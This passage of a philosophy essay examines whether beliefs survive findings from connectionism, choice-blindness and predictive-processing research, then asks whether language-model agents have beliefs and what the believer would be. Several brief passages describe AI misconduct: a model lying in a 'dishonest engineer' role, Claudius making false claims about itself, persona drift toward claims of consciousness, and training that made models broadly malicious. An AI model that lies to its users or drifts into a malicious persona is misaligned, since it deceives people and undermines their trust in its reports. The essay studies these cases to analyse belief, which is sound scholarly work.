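Some critics replied that the networks were toys and that nobody could train one on even a few thousand propositions. That objection is weaker now, because language models are neural networks that answer questions on almost anything. Whether those models keep individual facts apart is a question for experiment. Another objection, which still has some force, is that these networks needed retraining to learn a single new fact, whereas Henry can remember that the keys are in the refrigerator after being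 told once.

### Looking for the belief at another level

The network may keep its facts separate in a way that is hard to see. A computer may scatter the parts of one stored sentence across its memory, yet someone who understands the system can delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to find one. Egan cites a very simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or remove a single representation even though it is spread over many connections.

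Others suggested that the belief is the pattern of activity across the four hidden units when the network receives "Dogs have fur". Each proposition produces a different pattern, but the pattern disappears when the next proposition arrives, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the dispositions to respond correctly about dogs and about fish can't be separated, because the same weights produce both. So it still makes no sense to say that one was active while the other was idle.

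Egan thinks the argument fails earlier, at the move from step 2 to step 3. A state can be a cause even if it isn't a distinct unit in a more basic science. Geneticists say a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. The gene's complicated chemical structure probably has no special significance in biochemistry, but it doesn't follow that the gene causes nothing. Similarly, Clouseau's belief about the train could be a distinct cause in a psychological description of him, even if nothing in a description of his brain's connections corresponded to it.

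Egan also denies that ordinary speakers have any opinion about how the brain stores beliefs. Children ascribe beliefs competently by six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have views about the brain's architecture by then. Adults agree remarkably well about who believes what, although they disagree about what beliefs are or have no idea. Egan goes further than Jackson and Pettit, who make a similar claim, because she supports hers with research on children and on how people explain behaviour, not only with imagined cases.

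The philosopher Martin Davies tried to find such a commitment elsewhere. Someone who learns that Oscar is a bachelor concludes that Oscar is unmarried, and will reason the same way about Elmer. Davies thinks we ordinarily take both inferences to come from one capacity, mastery of the concept of a bachelor, and that this requires a single inner mechanism at work in both. Networks like those of Ramsey and colleagues may contain no such mechanism. In one well-known description, the patterns of activity for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar share no part, only a family resemblance. Egan answers that most people would accept talk of one capacity but have never considered what mastering a concept involves.

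This seems right about storage, but it leaves the question of causes partly open. Ramsey and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. She goes there, and we assume that only one of these desires may have caused her to go. What could make that true if her brain keeps no separate record of each? It can't simply be that she would have stayed home without that desire, because she would have gone anyway for the other reason. But suppose she walks past her computer to the assistant's desk, finds it empty and goes home. Her colleagues will reasonably say that she didn't come for the e-mail. Their evidence is a pattern in her behavior, which a network could produce as well as a semantic memory could. In some cases no such pattern will exist, and then there may be no answer. Ramsey and colleagues say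 only that we expect such questions typically to have an answer.

Most people would settle the matter by asking Alice.

### The reasons people give

Psychologists have found evidence that Alice may give a poor account of her own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report a study in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers suggested it might have.

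In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Eight such pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, in this case Tide, and on average they doubled the rate of those answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

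Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause someone to make that choice. A study of 152 students supports this. The students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some of them without a passage about the messiness of a baby's crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students whose version left it out predicted much the same effect, so the readers' experience of the passage gave them no advantage over people who were guessing.

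These results cast doubt on people's ability to say what caused their judgements, but not on whether they hold those judgements. A shopper who says that the right-hand pair is the best presumably believes it, whatever led her to that view. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, arguing that philosophers and psychologists have used the stocking experiment in a way that confuses introspecting a decision with knowing its psychological causes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the reasons people gave may sometimes have mattered more than the factor the experimenters varied. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out to be no more accurate than the participants' reports.

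Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed more threatening experiments, which bear on whether people's reported states cause their behaviour. In one, people who feared snakes looked at pictures while listening to what they took to be their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but never at the pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds meant nothing, but they did not report being any less afraid. Most of the experiments in the review similarly found a change in behaviour but no significant change in what people said. In the five cases where Nisbett and Wilson could find the correlation between the two, it was close to zero.

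These experiments don't show that speech and action fail to match in general, which would be a reason to doubt that anything fills the role of belief. Most of them were about fear, pain or other feelings, and folk psychology has always included the idea that people misjudge those. The experimenters also used subtle influences that participants had no reason to suspect. There is no such mismatch in ordinary cases, such as when Heddy says that she will be on the noon train and then catches it.

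People can be wrong about what they used to believe, as well as about their reasons. George Goethals and Richard Reckman, whose experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, asked high-school students for their views on thirty issues, including whether to bus children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they grouped three students who agreed about busing with a fourth who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued the other side. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers, and told them that the answers would be checked. On average, those who had first favoured busing remembered having opposed it. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers accurately.

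Folk psychology would lead us to expect people to change their minds after hearing arguments, as the students did. But the students didn't know they had changed their minds, so someone who relied on their memories would wrongly conclude that their beliefs about busing were stable.

### Answers that change on the page

Nisbett and Wilson's article became one of the most cited in research on consciousness, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme had continued the work. Their own group had begun one by then. In its first experiment, participants chose the more attractive face from each pair of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of fifteen trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance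 Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Preferring one stranger's face to another's is hardly a settled conviction, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles and half rated issues from the Swedish news. The experimenters then asked the participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

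By this time, two of the three statements meant the opposite of what they had before. The original wording was on a slip of paper that had stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page. Someone who had agreed that governments should not carry out mass surveillance of e-mail now found the same mark next to a statement that they should.

Participants let slightly more than half of these reversals stand, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Over half of all participants (53%) argued for the opposite of their earlier view clearly enough that three raters, who read transcripts without knowing the original answers, all agreed on which position they were defending. People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but nearly a third of reversals at the ends of the scale went unnoticed. Those who thought of themselves as having strong moral opinions were no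 more likely to notice than anyone else.

This experiment casts doubt on the idea that beliefs are stable and consistent. If a woman believed a few minutes ago that mass surveillance was wrong, and now sincerely argues that it is right, it is unclear which she believes. Hall and colleagues point out that if she never had a real opinion, then by the same standard half the Swedish population might have no opinions on the most prominent moral questions of the day, and much survey research would be measuring nothing. They suggest instead that the participants were flexible in a way that may suit complicated questions.

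*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) gives reasons for caution. In this Argentine version, which used political statements, swapping people's answers didn't change how they intended to vote, unlike in earlier Swedish research. People were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so their original opinions apparently still had some effect.

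Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues made a more direct challenge in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025). They suspected that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. In their main experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the one they thought had a higher beauty rating. In eight of thirty trials, the computer showed them the picture they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice, while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

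Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants also picked out many swaps they hadn't mentioned. In total, they objected to or later identified 92.1% of the swaps. Ten people never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils widened both after swaps they reported and after swaps they said nothing about.

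Someone who picks out a swap afterwards may not have noticed it when it happened. They might have worked it out later by comparing the two pictures with what they remembered. But they would still have needed to remember their choice, so the choice left a lasting trace on either explanation. Participants' pupil responses are better evidence that they noticed at the time, though the experiment provides little evidence about swaps that participants neither reported nor later identified, because there were so few of them.

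Grassi and colleagues didn't test moral opinions, and their result doesn't explain why people in the park argued so fluently for the other side. Few of those people claimed afterwards to have sensed anything wrong, although the experimenters gave them several chances to do so. Still, they could plausibly have argued this way without losing their opinions. Their only evidence was their own mark on a sheet of paper, and since they didn't suspect a magic trick, many may have assumed that the sheet was right and tried to make sense of it. It is less clear now than it was in 2012 how much belief the park experiment shows to be missing.

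### Improvised, predicted or stored

The psychologist Nick Chater draws a much bolder conclusion from choice blindness and similar findings. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no store of beliefs and motives to consult. He thinks the brain makes up thoughts one at a time as they are needed, and people mistake them for reports of beliefs and motives they already had. He compares this to vision. If a computer tracks readers' gaze and turns all the letters outside a small area into x's, they don't notice and still feel that they see the whole page sharply, because they find proper words wherever they look. Similarly, on his view, beliefs seem to have been there all along because people can produce one whenever they ask themselves a question.

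Chater thinks people improvise from memories of what they thought and did before, much as judges rely on earlier cases, and this makes them fairly consistent. But the more consistent these precedents make people, the less his view differs from the folk one. If Heddy's brain reliably produces the thought that a hurricane is coming whenever it matters, and would stop doing so if the forecast changed, she has most of what her neighbours mean by a belief. A dispositionalist doesn't need the thought to be stored anywhere. Chater's account is most persuasive for the reasons people give and for opinions on questions they have barely considered, and least persuasive for facts such as the capital of New Jersey.

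Predictive processing threatens a different part of the folk role. Its supporters, among them the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, hold that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses, and uses its errors to make better predictions. In the simplest case,

new estimate = old estimate + k × (signal − old estimate)

where k is larger the more reliable the signal is. If Heddy expects a wind of 40 kilometres per hour, the gauge shows 60 and k is a quarter, her new estimate is 45. So far this resembles a theory of how people form beliefs. But the brain can also get rid of an error by changing the world to fit the prediction. On the more ambitious versions of the theory, that is how all action works. Heddy's brain predicts that she will see boards on the windows, and her arms move until she does.

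Folk psychology distinguishes beliefs, which people are supposed to change to fit the world, from desires, which lead people to change the world. If predictions play both roles, there may be no separate desires, and the rule that belief and desire together produce action would need rewriting. However, people often want things that they expect not to happen. Heddy wants her house to survive and fears that it won't. If her desire is really a prediction that the house will survive, we need to explain how she can also predict that it will fall down. Perhaps the two predictions belong to different levels of the brain's model or carry different weights, but that would be very similar to distinguishing desires from beliefs.

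Critics ask why people don't sit quietly in a dark room if the brain's only aim is to avoid surprise. Supporters reply that people also have fixed expectations of being fed, warm and active. The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that such answers don't yet explain how people are motivated. The word "belief" can also mislead readers of this literature, because researchers often use it for any probability that a brain area might encode, including one about the edge of a shadow. This is a stipulated meaning, so finding such states in the brain neither confirms nor refutes what the neighbours say about Heddy.

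Some philosophers reject both these views and argue that psychology still needs stored beliefs with an inner structure. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum collect evidence from research on vision, infants, animals and adult reasoning. They argue that the best explanation for much of it is that minds use representations made of reusable parts, which can combine in different orders and enter into logical inferences. For example, an animal might see food go into one of two cups, learn that the first is empty and immediately choose the other. It may be reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". This case has simpler explanations, such as that the animal avoids empty cups, so the argument depends on how well one hypothesis explains many findings.

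Mandelbaum also emphasises experiments in which people keep beliefs after the evidence for them is discredited. In a classic 1970s study, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores, which the experimenters later admitted were made up. Participants given high scores still rated their ability more highly than those given low ones. This is hard to explain if people simply improvise answers from the evidence they accept, because the participants no longer had any. Keeping the belief is irrational, but it is what one would expect if people store beliefs and can retain them after losing the evidence. Mandelbaum also suggests that people keep beliefs in several stores that are only loosely connected, which would help to explain why they contradict themselves.

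This weakens the case for thinking that the best psychological theory will contain nothing like a belief, though it doesn't show that human memory isn't a neural network, since a network might produce structured representations. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, gives an example from research on infants. Psychologists disagree about whether infants understand other people by representing their mental states or by following rules about behaviour. Moore argues that the mental-state theory has been more fruitful, and that it relies on the concept of belief even where psychologists use another term. He is replying to a moderate eliminativism, which holds that scientists will eventually split belief into several more precise kinds. He thinks they may do so one day, but haven't yet worked out what the kinds would be.

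Moore also stresses that psychologists use a refined version of the everyday concept of belief, so its success doesn't vindicate everything ordinary speakers say about belief. How much it vindicates depends on which parts of the everyday concept's role psychologists kept.

### What is left of the folk role

Perception still produces beliefs, and none of these experiments gives reason to doubt it. The shoppers could see stockings on the table, and the people in the park read the statements in front of them. Even the participants who defended the wrong opinion did so because they believed what they saw on the page.

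Beliefs still lead to other beliefs, but less reliably than the tidier folk generalisations suggest. People keep believing conclusions after losing their reasons for them, and they can argue for a view without noticing that it conflicts with what they said minutes earlier. Philosophers who insist that a believer must be fairly rational need a standard of rationality loose enough to count these people as believers.

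The connection between belief, desire and action still holds as a rough generalisation. It predicts behaviour well when the matter is plain and the person has a stake in it, but much less well when a small influence such as position decides which of four identical objects someone chooses. We need to revise the idea that whenever someone has two good reasons for an action, one of them must have been the real cause. Sometimes a pattern in the person's behaviour will show which it was, but otherwise there may be no fact about which reason was the real one.

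What people sincerely say is still good evidence of what they believe about everyday facts. On moral and political questions, a single answer is weaker evidence than pollsters and neighbours tend to assume. Asking again later in different words, and seeing whether the person acts on the answer, gives better evidence. People probably hold many of these opinions more or less firmly, which a yes or no doesn't show.

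Psychology most clearly undermines the special authority people claim over their own reasons. When someone explains why she chose as she did, she is often working it out much as an observer would, and she may do no better. People ordinarily grant one another this authority, so they have been wrong about that. But it isn't among the four causal relations that philosophers usually list as the core of the role belief plays in everyday psychology, and people discount each other's excuses often enough to show that they never relied on it completely.

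We still don't know whether beliefs are separate items in the brain. Ramsey and colleagues were right that a system can store many facts without keeping them apart, and human memory may be such a system. That would count against representationalists like Fodor, who identify each belief with an inner sentence. But it wouldn't show that Henry never believed his keys were in the refrigerator, since he went straight there for them before his nap and searched the bedroom for them afterward.

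## Whether the way language models work rules out belief, and what would be the believer

Henry's trip to the refrigerator was good evidence of what he believed, whatever was going on in his brain. Many people think a language model's behaviour can't be evidence of belief, because the way it works rules belief out. They say that a model only predicts the next word, that it can't check its words against the world, or that it is only playing a part.

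### Predicting the next word

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives a careful version of the point about prediction. When people ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he argues, they are asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. But knowing that a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour will probably end in "Burundi" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. "Little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" too, and there is no fact there to know. He thinks posttraining changes the question only slightly, so that people are asking which likely words the raters of answers would approve of.

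Shanahan is right that these are different things to know. But prediction is the task, and we can't tell from the task alone what states a system will acquire by learning to do it. Suppose a transcript records a search that found nothing, then forty lines about something else, and then the words "Since the configuration file is". A model that can carry the result of the search across those forty lines will predict the next word better than one that can't, so training will favour it. That doesn't settle whether the state carrying the result is a belief. But the fact that training favours better prediction doesn't show that the model is only predicting, just as the fact that natural selection favours leaving more offspring doesn't show that Heddy was only reproducing when she boarded up her windows.

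Researchers have found internal states in language models that concern more than the next word. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activity representing "rabbit" appeared inside the model before it generated any of the line, and this activity influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

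In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) say that people who call a model "just autocomplete" commit a simple fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. To conclude that a model has no beliefs, the sceptics would need to add that prediction explains everything the model does, leaving nothing for beliefs to explain.

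Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that an explanation in terms of prediction makes beliefs superfluous only if we can't accept both it and the explanation in terms of beliefs, and it is the better of the two.

They doubt that the two explanations usually compete. A neuroscientist's account of Heddy's movements doesn't obviously conflict with her neighbours' account, and a sceptic needs to say why machines are different. Predicting text also involves many more specific tasks, such as arithmetic when continuing "2 + 2 =" and logic when continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A model might fail to learn either, but the training doesn't imply that it must.

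Explaining the agent's behavior as next-word prediction is not clearly better than explaining it by belief. The prediction explanation is simpler, but it would fit anything the agent did, even deleting the project. The claim that the agent believes the file is missing could turn out to be wrong, because it leads us to expect that the agent won't try to open the file, will tell anyone who asks that the file is missing, and will change course if the file turns up.

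The agent no doubt learned all this from records of programmers at work, as a sceptic may point out. Heddy likewise learned from other people what to do about hurricanes. But those records contain no information about this folder on that afternoon. The agent wrote a new file because its own search found nothing.

Training a model to predict text does weaken some evidence about its mind. People often write about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing would describe feelings whether or not it had any. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this plausibly competes with consciousness as an explanation of those descriptions. The same reasoning weakens the sentence "I believe that the file is missing" as evidence of belief, but it weakens the evidence from the search much less.

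Critics also point to models' mistakes. If a student passes her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that failures like this can count against a model, but warn that a mistake may have another cause. Older models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens, not as letters. People, too, readily say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody infers that they can't understand questions.

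### A lean kind of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may cautiously ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, but should be much more careful about ascribing consciousness. They note that people already describe chatbots as having beliefs and desires, and they treat this as evidence of what the word "belief" covers, although science could overrule it. Similarly, everyday use of the word "plant" helped determine which natural group the word refers to, even though biologists now exclude kelp.

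They add that, on some respectable theories, a system needs fairly little to have a belief. On Fodor's theory, a system believes that the file is missing if it has an inner state that has that content and plays the usual causal role of a belief. They call such a state an F-belief. They don't insist that Fodor is right about human beings, whose beliefs may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion.

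One could object that Grzankowski and colleagues have made the question trivial by choosing an undemanding sense of "belief". They reply that F-belief isn't arbitrary, because Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of mental state. By Jackson's standard that isn't enough, since a kind can be real without being the one the programmer had in mind. But Fodor's conditions include the folk role, so an agent that fully met them would have most of what Heddy's neighbours attribute to her, and we could probably call its states beliefs without the "F". If it met them only in part, we would still have to ask which parts matter. Grzankowski and colleagues have shown that the way language models work doesn't rule out F-beliefs, but they propose only as a working hypothesis that models sometimes have them.

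### Checking words against the world

Shanahan has a better argument than the one about prediction. He holds that a system has no beliefs about the world we share unless it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Suppose Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob could look at a map or ask someone who has been there, and he would take back his answer if it proved wrong. A simple question-answering program can give the same answer but can do none of this. An encyclopedia contains the same fact, but no one thinks it literally knows where Burundi is.

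When he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the system, not proposing a theory of belief. His requirement concerns a general ability, so it doesn't matter that Bob can't check what Julius Caesar had for breakfast.

Shanahan argues that a bare model can't meet the requirement because it only computes which words are likely, but that the larger system around it might. He allows that the word "belief" is a little less misleading for a program that consults outside sources and corrects itself. He also discusses a robot in which a language model suggests steps, such as finding a sponge, while another component uses the robot's sensors to judge which are feasible. He is cautious about all such systems, and those he knew had few tools and small repertoires.

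Companies now routinely run models as agents. The agent in our example checked something outside the conversation, and the result affected what it did. So Shanahan's requirement no longer excludes language models in general, though it still excludes the bare model. Whether an agent meets the requirement depends on how well it responds to evidence, which we can only find out by testing it.

The agent learns about the disk mainly through text, and when the task ends it keeps nothing from the search unless the harness saves it. Neither fact seems to rule out belief. Sailors get their beliefs about the sea floor from instruments, and a patient who can no longer form lasting memories may still believe for a few minutes that the kettle is on.

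Shanahan also stresses that humans learn to talk by living among other speakers in a shared world, and that our common evolutionary history supports what we expect of one another when we speak of beliefs. Models lack this background, which is a good reason to be less sure what they will do next. But it is not so clearly required for belief, since Schwitzgebel's alien shares none of our history and we would still say that it finds plaid dungarees hideous.

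### Playing a part

Language models sometimes make claims about themselves that nobody should take literally. When Anthropic had a Claude instance nicknamed Claudius run a vending machine business in its offices, Claudius said it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin (2026) mentions the episode in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* as a reason for caution, since nothing else Claudius could do matched these claims.

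One response is to treat whatever a model says as part of a performance. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can talk about its beliefs and desires to predict what it will do without mistaking it for a person. They offered this as a helpful way to talk and took no firm position on whether the model has mental states of its own. Shevlin considers a stronger view, on which there is nothing but the role, and compares this "mere roleplayers" framework, as he calls it, with two others.

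On the "mindless machines" framework, ascribing beliefs to a model is both false and inappropriate. Its supporters often argue that we can already explain everything the model does as calculation. The main objection, which Shevlin also made with Grzankowski and colleagues, is that a system can have several correct descriptions, none of which makes the others redundant.

But Shevlin thinks the framework is right about some mental states. People with aphantasia report no mental images but can still do tasks for which others use imagery, such as imagining an object from another angle. We say they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with another kind of imagery, so our concept of imagery apparently includes something about how the mind does the task. Shevlin calls such concepts deep. He thinks the concept of belief is fairly shallow, because we ascribe belief based on lasting patterns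 in what someone does.

The mere roleplayers framework faces a difficulty because a role needs a player. We can predict what an actor's character will do because the actor, who has real beliefs and intentions, works out how the character would behave. If a model has no mental states, something else must explain why predictions based on its character's beliefs come true. A supporter might answer that the model stitches together fragments of human writing, much as people in a parlour game can produce a readable story by each adding a few words without seeing most of what came before. Shevlin thinks this explanation suits early models, whose voice and purpose shifted. It is less convincing for agents that keep to a purpose, take in new information and cooperate with one another.

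An actor who plays an engineer only has to look as if he is repairing something, but in the case of the missing file, the agent's repair succeeds only if the booking service runs afterwards. Even if "helpful engineer" is only a role, something had to keep track of which files were really there.

Shevlin prefers a third framework, in which language models are minimal cognitive agents that may have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. One objection is that this framework would also attribute beliefs to a chess computer, since we can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost any subject people can talk about, combine with each other and guide action in the world.

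He also suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how freely it enters into inferences. People with Capgras delusion, who insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, often don't work out who did it or why. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination. This is a good way to describe a model, but it leaves open how far along each dimension a state must be before the programmer may call it a belief.

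### The case for a full mind

Cappelen and Dever think Shevlin's kind of caution is unnecessary. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with human beings, although they deliberately say nothing about consciousness. They start from what they consider simple observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it's Paris. They then draw out what such observations imply:

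- Anything that can be relied on for correct answers to many questions about a subject knows something about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and so has intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever consider these inferences reasonable but take no position on whether they follow from the nature of belief. We reason this way about other people without examining their brains, and Cappelen and Dever see no need to study the network first. When critics object that ChatGPT lacks something, such as a body or any connection between its words and things, they reply either that ChatGPT has it or that a mind doesn't need it.

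The weak point is the opening observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A calculator also answers questions, more reliably than most people, but hardly anyone infers from its answer of 12 that it believes 7 and 5 make 12. If "answers" means only what a calculator does, then ChatGPT plainly answers questions, but it doesn't follow that it has beliefs. If the word means what Bob did when Alice asked about Rwanda, belief does follow, but a sceptic will deny that we can simply observe ChatGPT doing that. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives a reason to side with the sceptic here, which is that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human.

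Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say that ChatGPT understands them. They can also point out that, unlike a calculator, ChatGPT acknowledges its mistake and revises its answer if it names the wrong author of a book and a user corrects it. This difference helps their case because revising an answer is part of the folk role. But the argument then depends on how much of that role ChatGPT fills, which a quick look at a conversation won't settle.

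### What would hold the belief

Even if the agent's behaviour expresses a belief, it isn't obvious what has the belief. Suppose two programmers working on the booking service each start an agent, and both agents run on the same model. One agent looks for the configuration file in the usual folder, doesn't find it, and reports that it is missing. The other searches the whole disk, finds the file in a renamed folder, and reports that it is there.

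If the weights are the believer, they believe both that the file is missing and that it isn't. They also have no way to acquire either belief, because the searches don't change them. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that we talk to the abstract model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons include that a model doesn't change during a conversation and that it behaves too differently across conversations for one description to fit. He speaks of "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs. The weights do store whatever enables both agents to say that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, but each instance includes the weights, so each can have that belief too.

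The computer that runs the model is no better a candidate for the believer. A data centre in New York may process one step of a conversation, and others in Texas and California may process the next two. The machine that handled the search may have played no part in writing the new file. A single chip can also process many conversations at once, perhaps including both of these conversations.

Treating an instance as the believer avoids these problems, because an instance includes its own conversation as well as the weights. The two instances disagree, as colleagues might after looking in different places. Shanahan's argument suggests including the harness too, since neither instance could have looked anywhere without it.

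The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing lasts through a conversation except the written record. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains that he allows that a model might have momentary mental states at a single step, but thinks it is an illusion that one companion or assistant is present throughout. This matters for belief because the neighbours expect the state that sent Heddy for the boards to still be there when she picks up the phone.

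Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more than the record connects the steps. For each token, the attention mechanism computes a "key", which indexes some information, and a "value", which carries it, and the system stores both. At a later token the model computes a "query", compares it with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

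8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

such connections, each carrying 128 numbers. The plan to end a line with "rabbit" persists in this way while the model generates the words before it.

When a conversation moves to another computer, the system usually discards these numbers and computes them again from the transcript. Birch could say this proves his point, but the same weights applied to the same transcript give almost exactly the same numbers, so whatever state the empty search produced is present again and can influence the next command. Keeling and Street make a similar reply to Birch's comparison with a doctor who takes over a colleague's patient. If the new doctor were an exact functional duplicate of the old one, with the same memories, we might well say the old doctor's mind had continued.

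A company may switch models within a conversation, sending easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to a more powerful one. Chalmers therefore prefers to identify the believer with the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model can't use the old model's keys and values. If a switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might plan a different rhyme and write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit." They conclude that the conversation would contain one mind after another. In the case of the file, the switch makes little practical difference, because a new model that reads the empty list in the transcript will probably proceed as the old one would have, as would a colleague who took over the job. The switch is likely to lose only what the old model never put into words.

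### Characters and liars

Keeling and Street argue instead that the believer is the chatbot's character. They compare a chatbot with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. An observer can predict the game by ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard, but Roberta's and Callum's own minds explain it more simply, so the game involves two minds, not four. Keeling and Street argue that no simpler explanation works for a chatbot, whose character emerges as the user and the model each predict the other. On an interpretationist view, the character then really has the beliefs that make the conversation predictable, however many models help produce it.

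It seems that an instance with beliefs could explain its character just as Roberta explains the queen. The account also fits conversations better than it fits agents, which may work for hours with no user to help sustain a character.

Beckmann and Butlin take characters seriously for a different reason: some of them appear to have a stable basis inside the model. In one conversation, the model Qwen 3 32B gradually stopped sounding like an assistant and began to claim that it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin slightly altered the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier words, but left the text unchanged. They asked the model who it was ten times with the alteration and ten times without it. It called itself a language model every time with the alteration, and a "ghost in the machine" every time without it. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that rereading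 a character's earlier words is not the only reason the model stays in character.

If a new character means a new believer, then an agent that changed character after its search would become a different believer. That would be odd, because the new character would have access to everything the old one had found out. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge this problem. They also consider treating a character as a single mind wherever it appears, so that both programmers would be working with the same helpful assistant. That assistant would believe both that the file is missing and that it isn't. They think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times after different experiences. However, a person can usually remember the earlier belief and correct it, while neither agent will learn of the other's search unless someone passes on the result. To predict what the two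 agents will do, we would still need a separate list of beliefs for each.

Suppose that after the agent finds the file, a programmer tells it to play a dishonest engineer, and it says the file is missing. The engineer must believe the file is there, or he wouldn't be lying, so the statement doesn't express what the character believes. It doesn't express what the instance believes either, if the instance has beliefs, because the search result is still in its context and would guide it if the programmer ended the role-play and asked for a copy of the file.

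If the programmer asks it to play an engineer who honestly thinks the file is gone, the words are the same, but the character believes that the file is missing while the instance still has the information that it isn't. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that roles can be shallow in this way. Models that convincingly played historical figures kept largely the same internal representations of what is true. Other training, which made models malicious across many unrelated subjects, changed those representations more broadly. Some changes of character may therefore affect what a model treats as true and not just what it says, and one could not tell whether this had happened from the sentence "The file is missing" alone.

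## Testing belief through what a model says and does

The words "The file is missing" don't by themselves show whether they express a belief, a lie or a line in a role-play. To find out whether a colleague believes what she says, we look at what else she says and does. If she asks someone for a backup, warns the people waiting for the booking service and stops looking in the folder, the belief that the file is missing explains all three actions. Interpretationism and dispositionalism both suggest testing a language model this way. We ascribe a belief to it based on some of its responses, then check whether that belief predicts many others.

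A clock is predictable, but nobody thinks it believes that it is noon, so predictability alone isn't enough for belief. In a blog post, the machine learning researcher Bryan Wilder argues that we must predict the system's behaviour from beliefs and goals that would make that behaviour at least somewhat rational. Without a standard like this, we could explain any behaviour by making up a belief to fit it. If Heddy burned her boards, for example, we could say she believed that smoke drives hurricanes away.

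### Sixteen questions about one patient

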